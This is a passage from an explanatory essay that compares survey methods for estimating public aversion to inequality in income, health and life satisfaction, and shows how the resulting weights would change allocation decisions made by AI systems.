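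| 3 | €1.50 | 24% | €1,540, €2,580, €4,340 | 58% |

Answers to the transfer question imply a median α below 0.5, and answers to the wage question imply one above 3. About a third of respondents couldn't say whether they supported the transfer, but even among those who gave an opinion, supporters were a minority in every version.

The gap is somewhat wider than these labels suggest. In the wage version that tests α = 1, the product of the three wages is a third higher in the less equal society. Someone with an α of 1 should therefore choose that society, and someone indifferent between the two would have an α nearer 2. This is because the middle wage is 10% higher in the less equal society, and since the gaps between wages are also wider there, the average wage is more than 10% higher.

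Individual respondents' answers also conflict. Of the 669 people who took a side on both questions, 320 rejected the transfer but chose the more equal wages. Each respondent's two questions tested the same α, so no single α fits that pair of answers. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.08, where 1 would mean that they put people in the same order.

However, people who supported the transfer or the more equal wages were also more likely to want steeper taxes on high incomes and better benefits. For most of these opinions, the link remained after Pirttilä and Uusitalo controlled for age, income, education and political views. The answers to each question therefore reflect something about a person's views, even though the questions do not measure a common α.

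### Why the answers differ

Dislike of risk probably raises the estimates from grandchild questions, because the grandchild could end up anywhere in the income distribution. Costa-Font and Cowell found that people who avoid financial risks were somewhat more averse to inequality, though this explained little of the difference between respondents. But risk can't account for the gap, because surveys in Ontario and Finland both gave a median above 3. The people in Ontario were choosing for a country they would never live in, and the Finns with jobs knew roughly where they stood on the wage scale. The curve relating income to wellbeing doesn't explain the gap either, since it should raise α in both kinds of question.

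Resistance to taking money from someone is a more likely explanation. Among Finns in the top tenth of incomes, who would have paid for the transfer, 10% supported it and 76% opposed it. In the wage question, by contrast, the effect on a respondent's own wage made no clear difference. Self-interest is only part of the explanation, because even in the bottom tenth, who would have received the money, only 40% supported the transfer.

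Respondents who blamed the poor for their poverty were also less likely to support the transfer. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may want fair pay for workers without wanting unconditional payments to those who don't work. *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on redistribution, describes a similar split across Western countries, where people say they are increasingly concerned about inequality but don't support more redistribution. One experiment in the review found that the effort of the poor was the most important factor for both rich and poor respondents.

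Grimalda and colleagues also find little evidence that people worry about the efficiency costs of redistribution. This fits the Finnish answers, where support fell by only about six percentage points as the loss rose from 50% to 98.5%. Leaky-bucket surveys may therefore mostly measure how many people approve of taxing the rich to help the poor, while the size of the leak, from which researchers calculate α, hardly affects the answers. The Finnish questionnaire included no transfer without a leak. If most respondents would have rejected that too, the median α would be negative, which would imply a preference for inequality that is hard to believe given their answers about wages.

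Another explanation from Pirttilä and Uusitalo is that the transfer question states the loss openly, while the wage question leaves respondents to work it out. The Ontario survey provides some evidence against this. Its table showed the average income under each policy, so respondents could see what equality cost, and the majority still chose it.

Some people may also object to large gains at the top. One respondent in Ontario called the less equal policy "basically a gift to the Inc5 group", meaning the richest fifth. In the isoelastic formula, a gain to a rich person always counts as good, however little weight it gets. A respondent who considers it bad will reject the less equal society at any α, and the survey will record her as extremely averse to inequality. In the model that Carlsson and colleagues used, by contrast, welfare can fall when an already high income rises.

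The figures on the questionnaire may also influence the estimates. The Finnish transfer versions tested no α below 0.5, and the median was below 0.5. The Finnish wage versions and the Ontario versions tested no α above 3, and both medians were above 3. When answers respond so weakly to the figures, the estimate falls outside the tested range, above or below it depending on the wording. People may also anchor on the figures, taking them as a hint about what is reasonable. Testing for that would require giving different groups different ranges, which neither survey did.

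The Finnish survey can't show which of these explanations is right, because its two questions differ in several ways. One is about taxes and people with very low incomes, and the other about wages and people in work. A cleaner test would describe the same income changes to two groups of respondents, to one as a tax and a payment and to the other as a choice between two finished societies. Any difference between the groups' answers would come from the description.

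### One grant and two households

Suppose an AI system runs a council's home-insulation scheme and has money to insulate one more house. A household on £20,000 would save £300 a year, while a household on £60,000 would save £900 because its house is larger.

With an α of 0.2, which is in the range that Amiel and colleagues' students gave, a pound saved by the poorer household counts 1.25 times as much as one saved by the richer household. The poorer household's £300 then counts as much as £374 for the richer one, so the system insulates the larger house. With an α of 3, a pound saved by the poorer household counts 27 times as much, so the system insulates the smaller house. The choice changes at an α of 1, which is above both leaky-bucket medians and below the medians from Ontario and from the Finnish wage question.

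With different savings, the choice would flip at a different point, but the two values of α lead to different choices whenever the richer household would save between 1.25 and 27 times as much as the poorer one. That range covers almost every pair of houses for which the council would need a weight.

Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude that society probably needs different values of α in different situations. A designer who follows this advice has to decide which survey question the insulation scheme resembles. The scheme takes nothing from the richer household when it insulates the other house, so it looks like a choice between two societies. But taxpayers fund the grant, and some of them will see it as a transfer to the poor. The designer's choice of comparison will determine who gets the insulation, even though both values of α came from the public.

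## Surveys about health: whose extra years count for more

Health economists have done more than researchers in any other field to turn the public's answers into weights for official decisions. Analysts usually compare health programmes by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they add. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year at half that quality counts as 0.5. The standard method adds up QALYs regardless of who gains them, which is equivalent to setting α to 0. A newer method, distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, can give more weight to gains for people in worse health, but analysts need a value for α to apply it. They mostly get this value from benefit trade-off questions, in which people choose between a programme with the larger total health gain and one with more gain for the worse-off group.

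### Seven choices between two programmes

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, told members of the public that the poorest fifth of people in England can expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. Respondents then said which of two programmes the government should choose, or that the two were equally good. Programme A added 7 years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest. Programme B added 3 years for the richest fifth and, in the first question, 8 for the poorest. B's gain for the poorest fell by a year with each question, to 2 years in the seventh.

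Suppose someone chooses B as long as it adds at least 4 years for the poorest fifth, but chooses A when B adds only 3. The researchers assume that her switching point is halfway between, at 3.5 years. B then adds 6.5 years across the two groups and A adds 10, so she would give up 3.5 years of total gain. Her α is the solution of

65^(1−α) + 81^(1−α) = 65.5^(1−α) + 77^(1−α)

where the left side contains the two groups' healthy years under A and the right side those under B. The solution is 10.95. At the starting levels, a small gain to the poorest fifth therefore counts (74/62)^10.95 times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth, or about 7 times.

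In *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) used the same starting levels and worked out the α for each consistent sequence of answers. These are some of them, with "=" for "equally good":

| Answers to the seven questions | Years of total gain given up | α | Weight on the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAAAA | −1.5 | −2.1 | 0.7 |
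| B=AAAAA | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BBBAAAA | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| BBBBAAA | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| BBBB=AA | 3 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| BBBBBAA | 3.5 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| BBBBB=A | 4 | infinite | no upper limit |
| BBBBBBB | 5.5 | none | none |

Small differences in the answers change the weight much more towards the bottom of the table. Giving up an extra half-year raises the weight from 3.7 to 6.9, and giving up another half-year makes it infinite.

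### Relative and absolute gaps

Health economists call the isoelastic formula the Atkinson form, after the economist Anthony Atkinson. Its weights depend on the ratio between two people's levels, so it expresses aversion to relative gaps. The main alternative, the Kolm form, expresses aversion to absolute gaps. Its weight on the worse-off group is

e^(κ × gap)

where the gap is in years and κ is the Kolm form's own inequality-aversion parameter. Robson and colleagues calculated both from the same answers. The median respondent in England had an α of 10.95, with a weight of 6.95, and a κ of 0.15, with a weight of 6.20.

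The two forms give nearly the same weight here because both are fitted to the same switching point. They give different weights for populations in worse health. If the two groups could expect 42 and 54 healthy years, the gap would still be 12 years and the Kolm weight would still be 6.20. The Atkinson weight would rise to about 16, because 12 years is a larger share of a shorter life. A survey with one pair of starting levels can't show which form people follow, so the analyst has to choose.

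### Four surveys with the same median answer

Robson and colleagues had usable answers from 244 people in England. Of these, 82% would give up some total health to narrow the gap in health between rich and poor, 3% chose solely to maximise total health, and 16% favoured the richest fifth.

Other researchers have since asked the same kind of question elsewhere, with local figures for healthy life expectancy. Yang, Katumba and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Concern for Health Equity Into Resource Allocation Decisions*, interviewed people face to face in central Uganda. Two teams surveyed Americans online in 2023. Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, described the groups by several kinds of social disadvantage, while Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, described them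 by income. (The drug company Genentech paid for Slejko and colleagues' survey, and one of its employees helped to design it.)

| Survey | Healthy years shown (worse-off, better-off) | People analysed | Median answers | Median α | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 62, 74 | 244 | BBBBBAA | 10.95 | 6.95 |
| Uganda | 60, 68 | 165 | BBBBBAA | 14.70 | 6.30 |
| US, Slejko and colleagues | 59, 69 | 1,290 | BBBBBAA | 12.12 | 6.7 |
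| US, Shimamoto and colleagues | 58, 72 | 440 | BBBBBAA | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Netherlands | 62, 74 | 472 | BBBBAAA | 5.36 | 2.58 |

The median respondents in England, Uganda and both US surveys gave the same answers. Their α ranges from 9.1 to 14.7 only because the researchers showed them different gaps between the two groups. When the gap is smaller, it takes a higher α to justify the same sacrifice.

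This could mean that people pay little attention to the size of the gap. Slejko and colleagues warn of this, because the α would then depend largely on which groups the researchers chose to compare. But a single α could explain all four medians. The steps between questions are a whole year, so BBBBBAA fits any α above 7.4 in England and any above 10 in Uganda. An α of 11 or 50 would produce the same answers in all four surveys. To find out whether people respond to the size of the gap, researchers would need smaller steps and more varied gaps.

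The coarse steps also make the English estimate look more precise than it is. Robson and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for α from 10.95 to 10.95, because resampling their respondents never changed the median sequence of answers. But the median respondent's weight could be anything above 3.7. The figure of 6.95 comes from assuming that she would switch halfway between 4 years and 3.

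The Dutch and English surveys used the same programmes and starting levels, so the difference in weights reflects a real difference in answers. The median Dutch respondent switched a year earlier, which lowered the weight from about 7 to 2.6. Robson, Harlass and Brück caution against attributing such differences to national character, since surveys also differ in their samples, wording and checks on respondents.

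### Answers that yield no α

Slejko and colleagues could calculate an α for 1,290 of the 2,064 people who completed their survey. (Their abstract gives 1,864 complete responses, but excluding 774 people leaves 1,290 only if the total was 2,064.) Shimamoto and colleagues could calculate one for just 440 of 965 people.

A sequence of answers yields an α only if it has at most one switch, from B to A. Many of the excluded respondents switched back and forth, or chose A and then moved to B when B had become worse. Others answered "equally good" more than once, including 39 in Slejko and colleagues' study who did so on all seven questions. These respondents may have had a considered view that the method can't represent. But when Shimamoto and colleagues accepted two or three "equally good" answers in a row, they could include only 32 of the 525 respondents they had excluded. They think the main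 problem is that the task is unfamiliar and mentally demanding.

The consistency check catches most people who click at random, since only 15 of the 2,187 possible sequences pass it. But it lets through anyone who clicks the same button seven times. In Shimamoto and colleagues' sample, 30% of usable respondents always chose A and 35% always chose B. The researchers suggest political polarisation in the US and careless answering as possible reasons.

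Carelessness probably explains much of this. Slejko and colleagues admitted only people who had read a bar graph correctly and passed two practice questions. Of these, 8% always chose A and 20% always chose B. In the Netherlands, Robson and colleagues let everyone finish, then sorted them by comprehension, speed and consistency. The share who always chose A was 18.3% in the lowest-quality group and 1.1% in the highest-quality group. The share who always chose B was 19.8% in the lowest and 4.9% in the highest.

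Screening can make a sample less representative, though. The Dutch researchers analysed only 472 of the 1,101 people who finished, and older, poorer and less educated people were more likely to be excluded. The researchers reweighted the sample by age, sex and education, but this can't correct for other differences between the people they kept and the people they excluded. A health service that used the result would be weighting gains to poor people by the answers of a sample that left many of them out.

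### People who refuse any trade

Some respondents give all priority to the worse-off group, however much everybody else loses. Those who answer BBBBB=A are indifferent between the programmes when both add 3 years for the poorest fifth, even though A adds 4 more years for the richest. They give no weight to gains for the richest fifth, so their α is infinite.

Some people choose B every time, even in the last question, where B adds 2 years for the poorest and 3 for the richest, while A adds 3 and 7. They choose the programme that is worse for both groups because it leaves a smaller gap. No α fits this choice, since the isoelastic formula always counts a gain as good. Researchers call these respondents egalitarians, along with others who would accept a smaller gain for the poorest to narrow the gap. Egalitarians made up 27% of the English sample and 41% of Shimamoto and colleagues'. Some of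 those who always chose B may have stopped reading the numbers, but 4.9% of the most carefully checked Dutch respondents did the same, so a few people probably do prefer the smaller gap.

Researchers report the median α, the value for the middle respondent when all are ranked, because even one infinite value makes an average impossible. A respondent who refuses any trade therefore affects the median no more than one who is slightly more averse to inequality than the median respondent. This works only while people who refuse any trade are a minority. In earlier Spanish surveys the median respondent chose B every time, so there was no α to report.

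In a divided sample, a few respondents can also change the median a lot. Only 35 of Shimamoto and colleagues' 440 respondents gave the median sequence of answers. If 22 people at or below the median had refused every trade, the median α would have been infinite. If 15 of those at or above the median had switched half a year earlier than the median respondent did, the weight would have been 3.8 instead of 7.2.

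An alternative is to average the years of total gain that people would give up, which is finite for everyone. Shimamoto and colleagues assign values from −1.5 years, for people who always choose A, to 5.5, for people who always choose B. By their figures, the average is 2.4 years, compared with a median of 3.5. Giving up 2.4 years corresponds to a weight of about 2.5, roughly a third of the weight they report. Neither statistic is the correct one, and the average depends on the values assigned to people who never switched. But the choice between them changes the weight more than the difference between England and Uganda does.

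### Aversion to poverty or to poor health

In these surveys, the poorer or more disadvantaged group is usually also the less healthy one. A respondent who favours that group may do so because its members are poor or because they will have fewer healthy years. The reason matters to anyone who uses the weights, because an AI system that ranks patients may have data on their health but not their income.

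McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, reviewed 15 UK studies found in an October 2017 search. Eight found aversion to inequality in lifetime health, two found none and five had mixed results. Aversion looked much stronger when researchers named social classes. In one study, a gain to an unskilled worker with a life expectancy of 73 counted about 7 to 10 times as much as a gain to a professional with a life expectancy of 78. When other researchers compared people whose class was not given, and who would die at 60 and at 80, the weights were 1.37, 1.55 and 0.94.

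The type of question may explain this better than the labels do. All four benefit trade-off studies in the review named social classes, while the three low weights came from other kinds of question. When researchers in Leicester asked whether a rich person or a poor person should have priority for treatment, 92% of respondents said neither should, although the poor person's life expectancy was 15 years shorter.

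The Dutch survey tested whether labelling the groups by income changed people's choices. Respondents first chose between programmes for two groups described only by their health, then made the same choices with the groups labelled "Richest Fifth" and "Poorest Fifth". The median α was 5.36 both times. Of the respondents whose income preference the researchers could measure, 52% made the same sacrifice in both rounds, 31% gave up more when the worse-off group was poor, and 18% gave up less. Since the unlabelled round always came first, some people may just have repeated their earlier answers.

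Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, went further by removing the link between low income and poor health. They gave 337 people in the UK a budget to divide among three imaginary individuals using sliders. A multiplier set how many healthy years each unit of the budget bought for each individual. Suppose each unit buys Ann twice as many healthy years as Ben. Someone with an α of 1 gives them equal shares of the budget, so Ann ends up with twice as many healthy years. Someone with an α of 3.2 gives Ben a larger share, so Ann ends up with only 24% more healthy years than Ben. As α grows very large, their healthy years become equal.

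In the first ten rounds, participants saw only initials, and their median α was 3.2. In the next ten, they also saw each individual's income, which was unrelated to how well treatment worked. The researchers then estimated α separately from any preference for rich or poor, and the median α was 3.5. Most participants (71.5%) showed no clear preference by income, while 23.4% favoured the poorest individual and 5.0% the richest. In a final set of rounds, learning that low income had caused someone's disadvantage made no difference on average. Most of these participants therefore cared about poor health itself.

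This method also allows for mistakes, so the researchers didn't have to discard people whose choices were inconsistent, although they excluded 44 who failed a comprehension test. The Atkinson form fitted the choices slightly better than the Kolm form. The estimate still depended on how the researchers combined people, and fitting a single α to everyone's choices together gave 1.39, less than half the median.

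### From surveys to decisions

The weights can change which policy is preferred. For an English bowel cancer screening programme, analysts compared two ways of spending the same budget on reminders. Sending them to everyone would add 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, while targeting people on low incomes would add 3,850, so the standard method favours reminders for everyone. Robson and colleagues recalculated the gains with their α of 10.95, valuing each outcome at the level of health that would be just as good if everyone had it. The targeted reminders then came out ahead, by 3,310 to 3,260. The preferred option changes at an α of 8, so reminders for everyone would still be preferred at the Dutch median of 5.36.

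Researchers have also used the English estimates to evaluate a low-emission zone in West Yorkshire and programmes that help people stop smoking. These analyses were not decisions by a health agency. In 2019 McNamara and colleagues called for a reference value for α, to be set by NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, or by a similar organisation. In July 2026 Robson and colleagues still described equal weights as the convention in economic evaluation, and offered the Dutch estimates as inputs for future studies.

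### An α that fits only one scale

A designer might be tempted to take 10.95 as the public's general aversion to inequality and apply it to other decisions. In England it produces a weight of only about 7 because the two groups' healthy life expectancies differ by about a fifth. The same α has very different effects where people are further apart:

| Who is compared | Ratio of levels | Weight at α = 10.95 |
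|---|---|---|
| Groups with 62 and 74 healthy years | 1.19 | 7 |
| Individuals with 40 and 80 healthy years | 2 | 2,000 |
| Households on £20,000 and £60,000 | 3 | 168,000 |
| People at 2 and 9 on a life-satisfaction scale | 4.5 | 14 million |

With this α, saving a penny for the household on £20,000 in the home-insulation scheme would outweigh saving more than £1,600 for the household on £60,000. On the life-satisfaction scale, the system would in effect ignore the person at 9. The α fails even within health, because it comes from questions about the averages of large groups, and individuals differ far more than those averages do. An AI system that used it to rank patients would give nearly absolute priority to whoever had the fewest healthy years ahead of them in total.

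The Kolm form has a different problem. Its κ of 0.15 is a rate per healthy year, so if it is applied to life satisfaction, the weights depend on the units of the scale. The person at 2 gets a weight of about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, but about 40,000 if the same answers are rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

The designer could instead keep the weight of 7 and work out a new α, which is about 1.3 for people at 2 and 9 on the life-satisfaction scale. That number is usable, but it assumes that people mind a gap of 7 points in life satisfaction as much as a gap of 12 healthy years, and nobody asked these respondents whether they do.

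## Surveys about life satisfaction: ratings and gambles

Two British research teams have asked the public about life satisfaction directly, so a designer doesn't have to convert a weight taken from health. Life satisfaction is a person's rating, from 0 to 10, of how satisfied they are with their life overall. It is closer than income or healthy years to what a designer would want an AI system to promote. One team asked people to rate improvements on a slider, and their answers give an α of 0.48. The other asked people to choose between gambles, and their choices imply an α between about 1.8 and 3.5.

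### Rating one point at a time

For *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Richard Layard and Ekaterina Oparina surveyed 2,068 adults in August 2025 through the polling company YouGov. Respondents first rated their own lives. They then saw how people in the UK usually answer the same question, and read that policymakers have limited budgets and must decide whom to help. The main question was how valuable it is to help someone gain one point, depending on where that person starts. Layard and Oparina fixed the value of moving from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents set a slider between 0 and 100 for each higher step.

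| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rating | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina fit the isoelastic formula to the logarithms of these ratings with median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, so a few extreme answers have little influence. They leave out the step from 2 to 3 because respondents didn't choose its value. The result is 0.48, and the two ends of the table give the same number. The starting level triples from 3 to 9 while the median rating falls from 83 to 49, so

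α ≈ ln(83/49) / ln 3 = 0.48

Other reasonable choices change the estimate somewhat. Including the fixed step lowers it to 0.39. The main estimate drops the 353 ratings of zero because zero has no logarithm. Recoding them instead gives 0.42. Using ordinary least squares, which gives extreme answers more influence, raises the estimate to 0.62.

Layard and Oparina use two imaginary policies with the same cost to show how the weights can change a decision. Policy A moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and policy B moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. If every point counts the same, B is better. With the median ratings, A is worth 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 and B is worth 1,500 × 50 = 75,000, so A is better. Under the isoelastic formula, A is better if α is above about 0.29, and all four estimates are above that.

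A single α of 0.48 fits the ratings only roughly. The medians fall slowly between levels 3 and 6, which corresponds to an α of 0.27, and much faster between 6 and 9, which corresponds to 0.84. Layard and Oparina checked the individual answers and found only a slight bend at the top of the scale. But if a designer sets the weight at level 2 to 100 and applies an α of 0.48, a person at level 6 gets a weight of 59, whereas the median respondent gave 69.

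The ratings are also somewhat ambiguous. The instructions describe 100 as the worth of the first step, but the slider runs from "Not at all Important" to "Very Important". Someone who sets the last step at 50 may mean that it is half as valuable as the first, or only that it is fairly important. The policy example depends on the first meaning, because it multiplies the ratings by numbers of people. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up, so they could rate every step highly without seeing that this would favour policy B.

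### Respondents who found the question meaningless

After the ratings, respondents reported whether the questions had made sense to them.

| Did the questions make sense? | Share of respondents | α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all) | 21% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.68 |
| 5 (completely) | 27% | 0.61 |

People who struggled tended to give every step the same rating, which produces an α near zero. Someone who believes every point counts equally would give the same answers, so the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish this belief from confusion. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality.

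They are probably right that confusion lowers the estimate, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. A respondent who thinks every point counts equally might well say that a question asking her to rank them makes no sense. Her answer about comprehension would then reflect her view, and removing her would remove a real opinion. Removing everyone who struggled would also favour educated people. After Layard and Oparina allowed for other characteristics, people with degrees rated the questions 0.69 points clearer on the five-point scale than people with the fewest qualifications did.

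### Happier people and richer people

Respondents' own life satisfaction made a clear difference to α, but only near the top of the scale. Their α was about 0.5 at every level up to 7, then 0.32 at 8, 0.24 at 9 and 0.14 at 10. People at 9 or 10 would choose policy B in the example, since their α is below 0.29.

This could be self-interest, because a system that favours unhappy people would do little for someone who rates their life at 9. Happy people may also know better what the last points on the scale are worth. Either way, the mix of respondents affects the result. In this sample, 20% rated their lives at 4 or below and 10% at 9 or 10. The official UK figures that respondents read before the question were about 5% and about 25%. A sample that matched those figures would probably have produced a lower α.

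α was 0.54 among people with household incomes of at least £60,000 and 0.44 among those below £20,000. Self-interest doesn't explain this difference, because richer people in the survey were also somewhat happier. These comparisons cover one characteristic at a time, so the richer group may be more averse to inequality only because more of its members have degrees and understood the task.

Younger people also seemed more averse to inequality than older ones, with an α of 0.55 at ages 18 to 34 and 0.36 at 55 and over. This difference depends on the method, since least squares gives 0.67 and 0.61, which are too close to distinguish statistically. Men had a higher α than women with either method, whereas Carlsson and colleagues found that women were more averse to inequality when asked about imagined societies and lotteries.

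### Gambles for oneself and for a population

For *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026), Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues recruited 300 people in the UK through an online research platform in April 2025. Participants read descriptions of five lives, from that of a person with a job, relationships and sport that bring them joy to that of a lonely person who is physically unable to work. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Half the participants chose between the descriptions before rating them, and the other half chose between their own ratings.

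In the personal gambles, participants imagined having a chronic health condition and choosing between two treatments. One would certainly leave them with a life satisfaction rating of, for example, 8. The other would take them to 10 if it worked and to 6 if it failed. In the societal gambles, they imagined being policymakers for a large group of people who were all at 8. One policy kept everyone there, while the other raised most people to 10 and lowered the rest to 6. The instructions told participants that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. Because participants chose behind this veil of ignorance, their answers to the societal gambles combine attitudes to risk and to inequality.

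Suppose a participant finds the unequal policy exactly as good as the equal one when a share p of the population loses. The total loss then balances the total gain:

p × (loss to each loser) = (1 − p) × (gain to each winner)

If λ is how much a fall of two points counts relative to a rise of two points, then

λ = (1 − p) / p

A λ of 1 means that losses and gains count equally. Cooper and colleagues inferred p from a series of offers. They first offered a policy under which half of the people lose. After each refusal they lowered the share, to 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million. They set p halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the last share the participant refused and the one she accepted. If she refused 1 in 5 and accepted 1 in 10, p is √(1/5 × 1/10), or 14%, and λ is 0.86/0.14, or 6.1.

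| Accepted | Refused | p used | λ recorded | λ that fits the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | nothing | 71% | 0.4 | below 1 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 32% | 2.2 | 1 to 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 14% | 6.1 | 4 to 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 3.2% | 30.6 | 9 to 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.3% | 315 | 99 to 999 |

The median λ was 2.2 in every personal gamble. It was 6.1 in each of the three societal gambles without deaths, and 30.6 in the one where the losers died. These medians can only take values from the fourth column, so each one represents a wide range. For example, the median participant's true λ in the gamble with deaths could be 10 or 90.

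When Cooper and colleagues averaged each person's answers over the three gambles without deaths, 87% were averse to inequality in society and 79% to risk in their own lives. The first number may be slightly too high, because the method can count someone who only adds up points as averse to inequality. Such a person is indifferent when half of the people gain two points and half lose two. If she breaks the tie by picking the equal policy, and accepts the unequal one when 1 in 5 would lose, the method assigns her a λ of 2.2.

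Cooper and colleagues also report that 73% were more cautious for society than for themselves, but the column heading in their results suggests that this figure includes people who were equally cautious for both. Equal scores are common when there are so few possible values. The median λ still differs, at 4.0 for society and 2.2 for oneself.

The design can't show that this difference comes from a dislike of inequality. Participants always did the personal gambles first, and only those gambles were about medical treatment. A policymaker who chooses the unequal policy also makes other people worse off without their consent, while a patient risks only her own health. Cooper and colleagues add that participants may have answered as if an imagined public were watching.

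People who were cautious for themselves were usually cautious for society too, with a correlation of 0.62. Some of the correlation may come from the method, since participants went down the same list of chances each time and may have habitually stopped at a certain point.

### Political views and small chances

Aversion to inequality had no detectable link with political views. Cooper and colleagues placed participants on a left-right scale using five questions, such as whether the government should redistribute income, and found a correlation of −0.05. They calculate that an observed correlation of at least 0.12 would have been statistically significant. But if the true correlation were 0.12, a survey of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

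Carlsson and colleagues found that left-wing voters were more averse to inequality than others. Their participants were thinking about incomes, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that life satisfaction may be less tied to party loyalties. The gambles also started from an imaginary equal society, so participants couldn't simply rely on their opinion of the present distribution.

Another possible problem is that people often treat very small chances as if they were larger. A participant who refuses a one-in-a-million risk may be reacting to the thought of the bad outcome and ignoring how unlikely it is. Cooper and colleagues tested this with a formula from earlier experiments, which converts stated chances into the weight people give them in decisions. With the settings for a typical person, a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of 2 in 1,000. The formula also changes the weight of ordinary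 chances, and with the same settings it lowers a λ of 6.1 to about 2.4.

The researchers calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual UK distribution, which has an average of 7.45. Using the median societal answers, this level was 5.69, so people would give up an average of 1.76 points for complete equality. Using the mean societal answers, it was 6.53, a sacrifice of 0.92 points. After the correction for a typical person, the largest sacrifice under any of their methods was 0.74 points. With the settings for the most extreme person in the earlier experiments, the sacrifice was 0.36 points.

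Participants remained averse to inequality under every correction, but the strength of that aversion is very uncertain. Nobody has measured how people weigh chances below 1 in 100, so the formula is a guess in that range. Correcting for small chances also didn't make the model fit participants' choices better.

### Why the two methods disagree

Layard and Oparina compare the two sets of results by setting the value of a rise from 2 to 4 at 100 in both. In their own data, a rise from 8 to 10 is then worth 54, because the median ratings add up to 99 for the two upper steps and 183 for the two lower steps. In the gambles, each λ is the value of one rise divided by the value of the next rise up, so a rise from 8 to 10 is worth 100 divided by three λs in turn. With a λ of 4.0 each time, that is 100/64, or about 2. Other ways of combining the participants' answers give 7.4 and, after a correction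 for small chances, 12.8.

Suppose an AI system can raise either one person's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 or several people's from 8 to 10. If it uses weights from the ratings, the second option is better when it helps at least two people. Using the gambles instead, it would have to help between 8 and about 60 people for that option to be better.

Rounding explains part of the gap. Someone who agreed with the median ratings would have a λ of only 1.2 or 1.3 in each gamble. She would refuse the unequal policy when half of the people lose and accept it when 1 in 5 lose, so Cooper and colleagues would record her λ as 2.2. Three such answers put the value of a rise from 8 to 10 at 10 rather than 54. The median answers to the personal gambles are therefore compatible with the ratings, but the median answers to the societal gambles are not, because refusing a policy under which 1 in 5 people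 lose requires a λ above 4.

Confusion biases the two estimates in opposite directions. A confused person who sets every slider to the same value gets an α of zero, while a confused or uneasy person who keeps refusing gambles appears extremely averse to inequality. The slider's labels may also discourage extreme ratings. To match the lowest estimate from the gambles, a respondent would have to rate the top steps at about 2 out of 100, very close to "Not at all Important".

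Unlike the ratings, the gambles involve losses. Raising someone from 8 to 10 may seem fairly valuable when nobody is harmed, but much less so when it means lowering another person to 6. This is a reason for a designer to prefer the ratings when choosing weights for a system that only hands out benefits. If the system can also take something away, the gambles are a closer match, but the designer would have to separate respondents' dislike of inequality from their dislike of causing losses.

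The written descriptions of lives are a less likely explanation. Participants who gambled over numbers answered much like those who gambled over descriptions, even though a lonely person who can't work might arouse more sympathy than the number 2. Layard and Oparina point out that surveys about income also produce higher estimates from choices between whole societies than from direct transfers. Researchers would have to ask the same people both kinds of question to find out how much each difference contributes.

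In both studies, the answers depart from the isoelastic formula, which implies that the value of a point falls quickly at the bottom of the scale and more slowly towards the top. Among the steps that respondents rated freely, the median rating falls by an average of about 5 points per step between levels 3 and 6, and by about 7 between levels 6 and 9. In the gambles, the median λ lies in the range from 4 to 9 at all three levels. Under the formula, λ should decline as people become happier, and no single α keeps it in that range at all three levels. Participants may have stopped at the same chance whatever the levels were, or the formula may be wrong for life satisfaction.

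### Conclusions for AI

In a 2025 preprint of the gambling study, under the same title, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues also draw conclusions for AI that the published version leaves out. Their first is that AI systems should be more cautious when they decide for other people, especially for large populations. The gap between the personal and societal gambles gives this some support, but they did not vary the size of the population, so they have no evidence for the part about large populations.

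The gambles also can't show whether people want caution or equality, because the safe policy was always the equal one. In most real decisions, people start at different levels. Suppose everyone in one town is at 3 and everyone in another is at 8, and an AI system can recommend an untested programme that would probably help the first town. Caution is a reason to reject the programme, even though it would probably reduce inequality. A designer who made the system more cautious because of these results could leave the worst-off people where they are.

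A second conclusion is that designers may have less need to model ideological differences, since aversion to inequality was unrelated to politics. At most, this means that party allegiance is a poor guide to people's weights. Participants still disagreed widely, and the middle half had average λs for society between 1.8 and 13.7. Designers have to decide how to handle that disagreement whether or not it follows party lines.

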